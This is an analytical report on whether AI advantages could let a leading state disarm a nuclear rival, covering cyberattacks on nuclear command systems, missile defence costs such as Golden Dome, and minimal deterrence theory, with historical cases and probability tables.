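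Bombing the whole command system would take an enormous attack. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) gives an estimate of 2,307 American command and communications sites that the Soviet Union would have had to hit. At two warheads per site, that is 4,614 warheads, not counting any aimed at the nuclear forces. The Soviets had enough warheads, but they could not have hit everything before American missiles fired, bombers took off and submarines received an alert. Surviving forces would have retaliated, though perhaps late.

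Doubt could weaken a laggard's leverage even without an attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional state in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear rival. The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon against the rival's NC3, a known weakness in their own NC3, both, or neither.

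No team that had only the weakness used nuclear weapons, although many analysts had expected a weakness to push teams into firing first, while they still could. In those teams, 60% of players in the milder scenario and 48% in the more severe one said the weakness had made them more restrained. One player reported doubting whether the team's nuclear deterrent was real. A laggard with such doubts will make fewer threats, and a leader that knows about the doubts will take those threats less seriously.

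### Why an attacker could not count on success

Old equipment has protected the American system fairly well. According to Herbert Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), many senior military leaders consider the cyber threat to it "fairly minimal", because most of its parts are connected directly by dedicated wiring and have few links to the outside world. Goldstein and Salib similarly note that the weapons themselves are not on a network.

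Lin expects this protection to weaken. The US is replacing the dedicated wiring with a network based on internet protocols, and plans to connect nuclear and conventional forces more closely. New missiles, submarines and aircraft will also depend on far more software, from many more suppliers. Pentagon testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems in other new weapons, mostly without being noticed. A small change to a program could make a submarine noisier. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) agrees that moving from analogue to digital equipment creates new weaknesses, but adds that it can make the system faster and more resilient.

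An accident in 2010 shows what an attack might do. A badly installed circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 nuclear missiles for an hour, about twice as long as a missile takes to arrive from Russia. But an attacker would have to cause similar failures in many systems at a chosen moment.

Redundancy makes it harder to stop retaliation by attacking communications. If an order can travel by five independent routes, and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each, it has only a 59% chance of blocking them all. Its chances would be better if several routes shared a supplier or a piece of software, because one flaw might then disable them together.

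The attacker would also have to stay inside the system undetected for months or years, since it can't know in advance when it will need to act. Lindsay (2019) considers it extremely difficult to get remote access to NC3 and keep covert control of it. Any upgrade might cut off the attacker's access, and the attacker might not notice until it tried to use it.

Like a strike on the weapons themselves, the attack couldn't be rehearsed on the real target, so the attacker would have to practice on a copy of the network built from whatever its spies had learned. Even the owner doesn't fully know how the network would perform. Lin notes that nobody has tested American NC3 from end to end in a real nuclear environment. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists regular tests of individual parts, including simulated missile launches twice a year, but finds that the overall probability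 of an order getting through is unknown. An attacker might therefore succeed more easily than either side expects, but it couldn't find out beforehand.

Discovery of an intrusion would be dangerous for both sides. Spying on a command network and preparing to disable it involve much the same methods, so a victim that finds an intruder can't easily tell which it is facing. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2021) warns that the US might misread an intrusion with no nuclear purpose as preparation for a nuclear attack. American defence officials have called attacks on NC3 highly escalatory. The wargame offers some reassurance, but its players learned of their weakness from an intelligence briefing, and finding a live intruder in the launch network during a crisis might alarm them more.

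### Retaliation without a capital

Some countries have arranged for retaliation to go ahead even if an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off from their forces. These arrangements limit what an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can achieve, but each adds some risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

British missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. An attacker can't alter the letter by hacking and can't know its contents.

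The main danger is that a submarine commander wrongly concludes that Britain has been destroyed. Silencing Britain's transmitters would create some of the evidence that might lead a commander to open the letter. But a hidden submarine is under little pressure to act quickly. Its commander can keep listening, so a communications failure lasting hours or even days need not lead to a launch.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called the "dead hand". According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts give people a role at the end, though popular accounts describe the system as fully automatic. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked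 and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Perimeter could have gone wrong if its sensors falsely detected an attack while the General Staff was out of contact. A cyberattack could cause both failures at once by feeding the sensors false data and cutting the line to headquarters. In 1983 the Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction, but a fully automatic system would have no one to make that judgment.

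Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened states might build an even more dangerous system, one that fires unless it receives, at regular intervals, a coded signal to hold. Suppose the signal is due once a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to arrive each time. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 1.8%, and any failure could start a nuclear war. The designers could require several missed signals in a row before launch, but that would give an attacker more time to destroy the weapons.

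Before a war starts, a government can also give commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons. As far as the public knows, only the American president can order a nuclear launch, so killing the president could cause a delay while officials worked out who was in charge. Delegation would remove that delay, but it would also increase the number of people whose mistake or breakdown could start a nuclear war. If each of 20 commanders had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one would do so over 20 years would be about 4%. Locks and two-person rules reduce the danger, but if a lock needs a code from the capital, an attack on the capital or its communications could still delay or prevent retaliation.

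Several teams in the wargame chose delegation or automation once they learned of a weakness in their NC3. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell its rival. A rival that believed this would have strong reasons to stay out of the network, but a computer fault that looked like sabotage might then start a nuclear war. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with automation the more confident they are in their second strike. By that logic, a leader that breaks into a laggard's network may push the laggard towards the arrangements most likely to fail by accident.

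### A threat that works only while it is secret

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state can't easily frighten a rival by threatening cyberattacks on its nuclear command, control and communications. Nuclear powers can display their missiles because an enemy who knows all about a missile still can't reliably stop it. A cyberattack, however, usually depends on a flaw that the victim hasn't noticed. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders had patches within weeks of its discovery. If a leader claims it can block a laggard's launch orders but gives no details, it sounds as though it is bluffing. To prove the claim, it has to reveal enough for the laggard to fix the flaw.

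Secret access is therefore more useful for breaking a promise than for extracting a new one. A leader that believes it can block retaliation thinks it can cheat at less risk. The laggard doesn't know this and may keep making threats that the leader no longer believes, with each side expecting the other to back down.

What happens depends on whether the access is real, whether the victim notices, and whether it can fix the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the following outcomes in a crisis:

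| | The attacker has access | The attacker has no access |
|---|---|---|
| The target notices nothing | The sides disagree about who is stronger, so war becomes more likely | Ordinary deterrence |
| The target believes it has an intruder it can't remove | It may give in, or fire while it still can | A bluff may work, or the target may fire |
| The target believes it has removed an intruder | The old balance returns, with more hostility | Hostility grows over an attack that never happened |

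They allow one exception to the secrecy problem. If an attacker had planted something in hardware that the victim couldn't remove quickly, the attacker could reveal it and demand concessions. But the advantage would soon pass, and the victim could go back on the deal once it had repaired the system.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state against a weak one, such as the US against North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to get into the other's command systems and the weak state is less likely to notice. They see the US and Russia as more evenly matched. If one country had a large enough lead in AI, Russia or China might end up closer to North Korea's position.

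How leaders would behave is uncertain. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that too much of the literature relies on unfounded assumptions about what cyberattacks can do and how decision-makers would respond. The wargame provides some evidence about how they would respond. In its severe scenario, 82% of teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those with both the weapon and a weakness. Many combined it with conventional attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons appeared in the plans of 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon, 11% of those with both, and none of the others. The 115 teams were split four ways, so 21% is only about six teams.

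More than 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The game did make the weapon unusually powerful. Teams were told that it would probably succeed and would cut off the rival's ability to launch. But they were also told that nobody knew how long the effect would last, and many ignored the warning. A real leader whose AI had broken into every other network it tried might be just as confident, and if that leader was wrong, the laggard could still fire its weapons.

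### What AI that finds and fixes flaws changes

By 2026, AI models could find, exploit and fix software flaws. In the British and American tests from July, the best American models nearly completed a simulated attack on a company network. Older nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment is a harder target because it uses unusual hardware, has few outside connections and runs on code an attacker may never have seen.

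The defender has the code for its NC3 systems, so it can run AI over that code for months in peacetime and test repairs on the real equipment. An attacker must first steal the code or work out what it does. Winter-Levy calls it an open question whether AI will help cyber defenders or attackers more. For old NC3 systems that rarely change, access to the code gives the defender a considerable advantage, since every flaw it repairs is one fewer for the attacker to find. But a network being modernised keeps gaining new code, which brings new flaws.

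Even if AI writes repairs quickly, they take time to install. A bad repair could itself cut off missiles, as the faulty circuit card did, so a careful military will test each one at length. If AI can find a flaw in a day but the military needs six months to approve the repair, the system stays exposed for most of those six months, even if the defender found the flaw first.

A laggard also has to decide whose AI to trust. Russia is unlikely to show its launch software to an American company. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own isolated computers, since the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by only about three months. That would probably catch most of the flaws that today's public models can find. It would offer less protection against an unreleased model that could find kinds of flaw the laggard's AI didn't recognise. Having fixed many other flaws, the laggard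 might then feel safer than it was.

AI can also imitate voices much more convincingly than computers could in CANOPY WING's time. A fake voice could confuse the conference that precedes a launch order, though it could not supply the codes that authenticate the order. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, slowing leaders' reactions, and that a third party might stage an intrusion and make it look like someone else's.

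A laggard could respond by going back to older technology. One player in the wargame wrote that the weakness encouraged a return to analogue command. Dedicated wiring and paper codes would leave the leader's AI less software to attack, but they might also slow orders, which is a serious problem for a country that must fire its missiles before they are destroyed. A laggard with most of its weapons in silos or garrisons could lose them during a half-hour delay, though one with a submarine safely at sea can wait.

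## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

If some of a laggard's missiles survive an attack and receive the order to fire, the AI leader can still try to shoot them down. The United States has worked on missile defence since the 1950s and spent more than $500 billion on it. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the country has yet to demonstrate a system that could stop even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Frederick Lamb, of the University of Illinois, and Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, are physicists who helped lead a 2025 American Physical Society study of missile defence.

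### The three phases of flight

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase). Its warheads then coast through space for most of the half-hour flight (the midcourse phase) and fall back through the atmosphere in the last minute or so (the terminal phase).

During boost, a missile is bright and hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys, but it is hard to reach in time. Even for North Korea, the easiest case, *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) puts the point of interception more than 500 kilometres from anywhere the US could base interceptors on the surface, with 100 to 200 seconds to get there. Missiles deep inside Russia or China can only be reached from space. But interceptors in orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to help.

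Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that China's newer silo-based missiles burn for about 190 seconds, and think an interceptor speed of four kilometres a second is the most feasible. If the defence takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and respond, the interceptor has 160 seconds and can travel 640 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about one four-hundredth of the Earth's surface, so keeping one interceptor in range takes roughly 400 satellites. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together would take about 8,000 satellites. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated 7,800 for the same task, using a more detailed model that Army Recognition describes. The physicists' study put the figure at about 40,000 for ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles. Part of the difference is probably decision time, since Stein and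 colleagues infer that the CBO allowed only about 15 seconds.

The attacker can shorten the time further by using missiles that burn out faster. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, the same interceptor could cover only 280 kilometres, and the defence would need five times as many satellites. AI could offset some of this increase by deciding faster. Cutting the response time from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed against the faster-burning missile by about a third. But nobody would have time to check the decision, and Stein and colleagues warn that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

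In midcourse the defence has much more time, but it must cope with decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Grego considers this the central unsolved problem for the 44 interceptors the US keeps in Alaska and California. Two MIT physicists point out in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that putting midcourse interceptors in orbit wouldn't solve it. AI can separate warheads from decoys only if the sensors record some difference between them, and an attacker can reduce the differences by putting the warhead inside a balloon too. An AI leader might build sensors good enough to detect the remaining differences, but it couldn't test them on decoys its rival had kept secret.

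A missile's route also affects whether it can be intercepted. The American system mainly covers the northern routes from Russia, China and North Korea. Russia's Sarmat missile, which had its second successful test in May 2026, may have the range to fly over the South Pole and avoid much of that system. Interceptors in orbit could still attack it during its boost phase.

### Defending a country or a continent

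The atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, so the defence can tell them apart in the terminal phase. By then, an interceptor has very little time and can protect only a small area around its launch site.

Israel's Iron Dome works because it faces slow, short-range rockets with small explosive charges. Lamb and Grego cite a claimed success rate of 80% to 90% against the rockets it engages. In 2024, Israel, the US and their allies had time to prepare and stopped 70% to 80% of the medium-range missiles Iran fired. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, the physicist David Wright says interceptors have become much better at hitting their targets, but doubts that Israel's results would carry over to defending the US.

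The contiguous United States is more than 350 times as large as Israel. According to the Cipher Brief, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile defence programme, was asked how many American cities had Patriot or THAAD batteries, the army's main terminal defences. The answer was "Today, none." If the US protected only some cities, an attacker could aim at the others.

An 80% success rate is also far less useful against nuclear weapons. Lamb and Grego describe a limited Russian or Chinese strike with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of hitting and the defence fired one at each warhead, about 12 would get through. With two per warhead, the chance of stopping all 60 would be about 9%. With four, it would be 91%, but this would take 240 interceptors and assumes that they fail independently and face no decoys.

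### What it costs to stop one missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender spends $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, and the attacker can win by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend 10 cents for every $1 the attacker spends.

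But that would be a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would make the two sides' costs equal. The defender will also usually need more than one interceptor. The table shows how much the defender must spend for each dollar the attacker spends, if decoys cost almost nothing and the defence can't recognise them.

| Targets released by each missile, with interceptors fired | Interceptor costs $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
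|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead, one interceptor | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| One warhead, two interceptors | $20 | $2 | $0.20 |
| One warhead and four decoys, two interceptors each | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| One warhead and nine decoys, two interceptors each | $200 | $20 | $2 |

Even if interceptors became a hundred times cheaper, four good decoys per missile would remove the defender's advantage. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, which helps the defender, but many carry several warheads. Pimpale's example also assumes that the laggard's costs stay the same. If the laggard's own AI made its missiles three times cheaper while interceptors became ten times cheaper, the defender would spend about $3 for every dollar the laggard spent, even if it needed only one interceptor per missile.

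Boost-phase defence avoids the decoys but needs many more interceptors, because most are out of range at any moment. The CBO's figures imply 780 satellites for each missile in a salvo, which would cost $78 million at $100,000 apiece. The same satellites would also cover other launch areas, so a laggard gains most by firing its missiles together from one place. The laggard could also shoot at the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small anti-satellite weapons. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed.

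### Could AI make interceptors ten times cheaper?

At the two launch companies Pimpale examines, eliminating research and overheads would cut prices by a factor of only two to three. If AI also halved production costs, which make up the remaining 31% to 51% of spending, prices would fall by a factor of roughly four to six in total.

The budget for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, gives a similar result. In 1991, auditors put the cost of 4,600 interceptors and their protective housings at $2.5 billion, and that of integration, project management and contract fees at another $3.9 billion. Eliminating all of these overheads would have cut the total cost by a factor of about 2.6.

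Pimpale expects larger savings in defence than in commercial spaceflight, because military products need more paperwork and staff with security clearances. Current prices suggest there is plenty of room to cut waste or produce at larger scale. The part of today's ground-based interceptor that rams the warhead costs about $60 million, while Brilliant Pebbles' planners expected to pay between $1 million and $4 million per interceptor in today's money.

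But mass production would bring much of that saving with or without AI. A $10 billion development programme adds $100 million to the price of each interceptor if the leader buys 100, but only about $320,000 if it buys 31,200, the number needed to fill a constellation of 7,800 four times. Automating research therefore saves the least per interceptor on the weapons that the leader has to buy in the largest numbers.

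Putting an interceptor in orbit would also cost more than $100,000, even if building it cost nothing. SpaceX charges about $4,200 per kilogram to low orbit on its Falcon 9 rocket, though its own cost may be as low as $857. At those prices, $100,000 would launch between 24 and 117 kilograms. Wright estimates that the kill vehicle, the part that hits the missile, would weigh 95 kilograms with fuel. Its protective housing brings the total to about 133 kilograms, not counting the booster rocket.

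The leader would also need many rocket launches. China's Hami field has 110 missile silos, and at the CBO's ratio, answering a salvo from all of them would take 85,800 satellites. If each satellite weighed half a tonne, a Falcon 9 could carry 35, so launching them all would take about 2,450 flights. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so maintaining the constellation would take more than one launch a day. A larger rocket such as SpaceX's Starship would help, but Stein and colleagues expect its capacity to go mainly to communications satellites and orbital datacenters.

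Even if engineering were free, the leader would have to build plants for rocket motors, propellant and infrared sensors, and find materials and workers for them. Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on better robots, but if AI could also build and run factories, production costs could fall much further, and a tenfold reduction would look far more plausible.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile from any adversary, including Russia and China. The plan for this programme, called Golden Dome, that Guetlein described in September 2026 starts with a narrower goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon will first combine existing systems to protect against a strike on national leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. It plans to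 finish this stage in 2028 and to add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

Space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in August, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* quotes Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, as saying that the Pentagon won't produce the interceptors if they prove unaffordable or impossible to scale up.

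Funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Golden Dome has committed all of the nearly $25 billion Congress has given it. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill, which the Senate majority leader has suggested is unlikely to pass. In November, Senate appropriators instead proposed about $9.8 billion through the ordinary budget and called for an independent cost estimate.

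Cost estimates differ widely because the Pentagon keeps the design secret. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly carry out Trump's order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* cites a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion from Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) gives $3.6 trillion for an expansive version. Guetlein says outsiders have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

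Interceptors in space account for $743 billion of the CBO's total. If AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost about $74 billion over 20 years, which the US could easily afford. But they could still engage only about ten missiles at a time, and the CBO expects a full Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the whole system. Grego's objections are therefore strong against a shield that works alone, but weaker if one country has a large AI lead, because the American Physical Society study looked 15 years ahead without assuming that one country's technology would advance far beyond everyone else's.

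### A shield behind a first strike

Suppose a laggard has 300 missiles and the leader's defences can stop ten. If the laggard fires them all, 290 get through. But if the leader first destroys all but eight in a surprise attack, the same defences might stop every missile the laggard has left.

Strategists call such a weakened response "ragged retaliation". The surviving crews may fire at different times and from scattered places, so they can't saturate the defence as a planned salvo would. Between launches, fresh satellites move into range. The laggard may also have lost the radars, lasers and anti-satellite weapons it was counting on to open a gap in the defence.

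In the earlier example of six submarines and 100 mobile launchers, the attacker had a 27% chance of destroying everything. Adding a shield that has a 90% chance of stopping the single missile from any surviving launcher, but can't stop all of a submarine's missiles, raises the chance that no warhead lands to about 66%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the submarines, since one Russian boat can fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads from one location.

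No sane government would start a nuclear war on those odds. But a laggard can't measure the leader's odds, and it may treat even a modest shield as preparation for a first strike. It could respond by building more missiles or by choosing weapons that the shield can't intercept.

### Weapons that avoid the shield

Cruise missiles fly close to the ground, below the reach of interceptors built to hit warheads in space. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* describes existing American defences against long-range ballistic missiles as ill-suited to stopping them. Golden Dome is supposed to cover cruise missiles eventually, but that would require radars and interceptors across the country.

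Interceptors in Alaska or in orbit could not stop Russia's Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city with a nuclear warhead. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would need more than three days to cover 8,000 kilometres. That would be too slow for a surprise attack, but the threat of retaliation can deter even if the retaliation would take days to arrive.

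Poseidon offers a laggard less protection against a leader that can also search the ocean. The submarines that carry it still have to survive the first strike, and a torpedo travelling that fast makes a lot of noise. A leader with sensors across the seabed might hear the torpedo days before it arrived, but would still need a weapon able to catch it.

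## How small an arsenal can still deter a far stronger adversary?

An AI leader that combined a first strike, an attack on communications and a missile shield might face only one or two warheads in retaliation. A state with a policy of minimal deterrence relies on a threat that small. It keeps enough weapons for a few devastating hits and doesn't try to match its adversary's arsenal.

Erästö (2022), in *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'*, puts the theoretical minimum at two weapons, one that the adversary might destroy in a first strike and one that it knows it can't destroy. In practice, almost everyone considers two too few. Proposals for a minimal American arsenal have ranged from 311 warheads to 1,000. Britain, France, India and Pakistan each had fewer than 300 when Erästö wrote.

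### France, Waltz and China

Fried's *What Has Really Changed* credits the French strategist Pierre-Marie Gallois with the idea of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. It became official doctrine under President Charles de Gaulle. Hyland's *French Nuclear Forces* (1985) summarises the idea as saying that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do more damage than its own conquest would be worth. The Soviet Union might have wanted to conquer France, but presumably not if it meant losing Moscow. This is the condition *p × C > G* again, with *G* as the value of conquering France.

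A small arsenal can deter a far stronger adversary only while that adversary has little to gain from attacking. A leader that could secure permanent dominance by disarming its last serious rival would have far more to gain than the Soviet Union had from conquering France. But a leader whose factories are already fully automated may have little use for a laggard's land and workers.

The French force fell well short of the doctrine. *Unfit for purpose*, a history by Pelopidas and Philippe, reports that de Gaulle at various times wanted to be able to kill a quarter of all Russians, half of them, or as many as there were French people, a range of 30 to 60 million. In 1959 the air force estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet defences alone. It fielded 36, and by the study's calculations they couldn't reach Moscow even with refuelling in flight. Pelopidas and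 Philippe conclude that France had no credible deterrent until 1974, when it had enough missile submarines to always keep one at sea. The Soviet Union didn't attack before then, but France also had American protection. Its ambassador in Washington wrote in 1962 that the main purpose of the French force was to trigger the use of the American one.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that a small arsenal can deter a far stronger state. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of its population and at least half its industry. Waltz called such estimates "absurdly high". He doubted, for example, that Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive and fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. He argued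 that a state can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, but needs to be sure before it attacks a nuclear power. A small nuclear state could therefore deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others guess that it had more.

China relied on a few weapons for longer than any other country. According to Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, it had about 75 warheads a decade after its first test in 1964. In the early 1990s it reportedly had only four missiles that could reach Washington, all of which sat in fixed silos and were slow and dangerous to fuel. Mao Zedong told the journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine". Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that anyone who wanted to destroy China would suffer some retaliation.

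Fravel and Medeiros call China's approach assured retaliation, because its leaders wanted a small force that could survive a first strike and hit back. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, modelled Soviet and American first strikes on China in 1984, 2000 and 2010 and found China's ability to retaliate far from certain each time. If China did deter its adversaries, it was because they could not be sure that a first strike would prevent retaliation.

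### The chance that one warhead arrives

Suppose each of a laggard's weapons has a 10% chance of surviving a first strike, and each survivor has a 50% chance of getting through the leader's defences. Each weapon then has a 5% chance of arriving. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* weapons arrives is

*1 − (1 − s × d)^N*

where *s* is the chance of surviving and *d* the chance of getting through. With 20 weapons, this comes to 64%, and the leader should expect one hit on average. With 300 weapons, it should expect 15, and the chance that none arrives is about one in five million.

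The table shows what happens if AI cuts either chance, or both, by a factor of ten.

| Survives first strike | Gets through defences | 20 weapons: average hits | 20 weapons: chance of at least one | 300 weapons: average hits | 300 weapons: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 64% | 15 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.5 | 78% |
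| 1% | 5% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.15 | 14% |

In practice, the leader gains more from better hunting than from better interception, even though the two count equally in the formula, because a shield that can stop ten missiles might stop three surviving missiles but not 30. To reduce the chance that any of 300 weapons hits to 1%, the leader would have to cut each weapon's chance of arriving from one in 20 to about one in 30,000.

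Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary quoted in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013), thought a 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. His figure was a rule of thumb about the will to retaliate rather than the ability. If the same threshold applied to ability, 20 weapons would still deter after AI had cut one of the two chances tenfold, but not after it had cut both. An arsenal of 300 would deter in either case.

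A laggard could build more weapons to make up for lower survival, but if survival falls from 10% to 1%, it needs 3,000 weapons to deliver the 15 hits it could once expect from 300. Extra weapons help even less if they all share a weakness. Suppose the leader's tracking system has a 10% chance of failing completely and otherwise finds every weapon. The average number of hits is the same as in the table's first row, but the chance of at least one hit is now only about 10%, whether the laggard has 20 weapons or 300. Adding a second kind of weapon, which the leader has to track by unrelated means with the same chance of failure, would raise that chance to about 19%.

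Two of the countries best known for small arsenals, France and China, are now enlarging them. President Macron announced France's increase in March 2026 (Perry World House, 2026). According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), China is probably moving towards retaliating on early warning of an attack, and will keep expanding its arsenal without aiming for parity with the US. Erästö had already cited China's growth as a sign that new military technology was raising the minimum arsenal needed for deterrence. France's stated motive is instead to bolster the security of other European states.

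### Two cities or twenty

Strategists disagree about how much a leader would care whether one warhead arrived or 15. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes Waltz's conclusion that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one." In his view, losing the first few cities would already outweigh what almost any war could gain, so further losses would hardly affect the decision.

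The rival school favours damage limitation, which means destroying enemy warheads before launch or intercepting them on the way. Waltz recalls that in McNamara's day, a state had a counterforce capability if it could reduce the enemy's forces enough to be "reluctantly willing" to accept the remaining retaliation. If each warhead kills half a million people, two kill a million and 20 kill ten million. This school holds that a country can recover from losing a million people but may not recover from losing ten million.

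The two views lead to different predictions for the second row of the table, where AI has cut the average number of hits by a 300-weapon arsenal from 15 to 1.5. Suppose the leader would gain $10 trillion by conquering the laggard and is sure that the laggard would fire any surviving weapons. If every hit costs $5 trillion, the expected cost has fallen from $75 trillion to $7.5 trillion, and the leader attacks. If the first hit costs $50 trillion and later ones add little, the expected cost is still about $39 trillion, and the leader does not attack. With only 20 weapons, the expected cost under the second assumption is about $5 trillion, which is less than the gain. A very small arsenal could therefore fail to deter even on Waltz's view of damage, although Waltz doubted that any government would gamble in this way.

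American planners have often favored damage limitation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes the retired general Russell Dougherty, who said the air force's philosophy "has always been counterforce" because the enemy's weapons do the harm. The article objects that destroying cities punishes an enemy only after that enemy has destroyed one's own society. The National Interest's *10 Reasons Why Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Is A Bad Idea* adds that the forces best suited to limiting damage are also the best at preventing war.

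These are good reasons to want fewer warheads to land once a war has started, but they don't show that a government would start a war in which it expected to lose two cities. A president might spend hundreds of billions of dollars to save 18 of 20 cities and still refuse to sacrifice the other two for anything a laggard owns. The argument for attacking is much stronger if the president believes war is coming anyway, because the choice is then between losing two cities now and perhaps 20 later.

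The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits Waltz's view better, though not perfectly. The US could have launched about 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union could have replied with only 30, according to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025). The US Air Force promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee all of them, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. However, the Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles, and a supporter of damage limitation could attribute this to American superiority.

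The US has never settled this question in its dealings with China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe the distrust among Chinese experts when American officials wouldn't say whether they accepted that each country could devastate the other. To Beijing, the refusal looks like a sign that the US wants to be able to escape retaliation.

### When stronger states held back

From 1945 to 1949, only the US had nuclear weapons, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Some Americans wanted to use their advantage. Waltz cites a speech by Francis Matthews, Truman's navy secretary, who thought the country should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

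The Soviet Union couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons before 1949, so minimal deterrence doesn't explain US restraint. Winter-Levy gives domestic reasons for it, but the US also faced two military obstacles. It had only around 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. An AI leader with thousands of accurate weapons and large robotic forces would face neither obstacle, though it might still have to answer to its voters.

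In the early 1960s the US considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. Waltz points out that a country can rebuild after a strike, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the territory. Cheap drones and constant surveillance could make repeated strikes much easier.

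In 1969, when Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike on China during a border conflict, China had a nuclear arsenal of two bombers and a few medium-range missiles. According to Wu, the Soviet Union did not think China could retaliate with them, and a former Soviet intelligence officer later said nobody feared China's nuclear potential. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov gave other reasons for restraint. He said a large nuclear strike would mean world war, and a small one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. As late as 1971, Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, told colleagues that America had some ability to disarm China.

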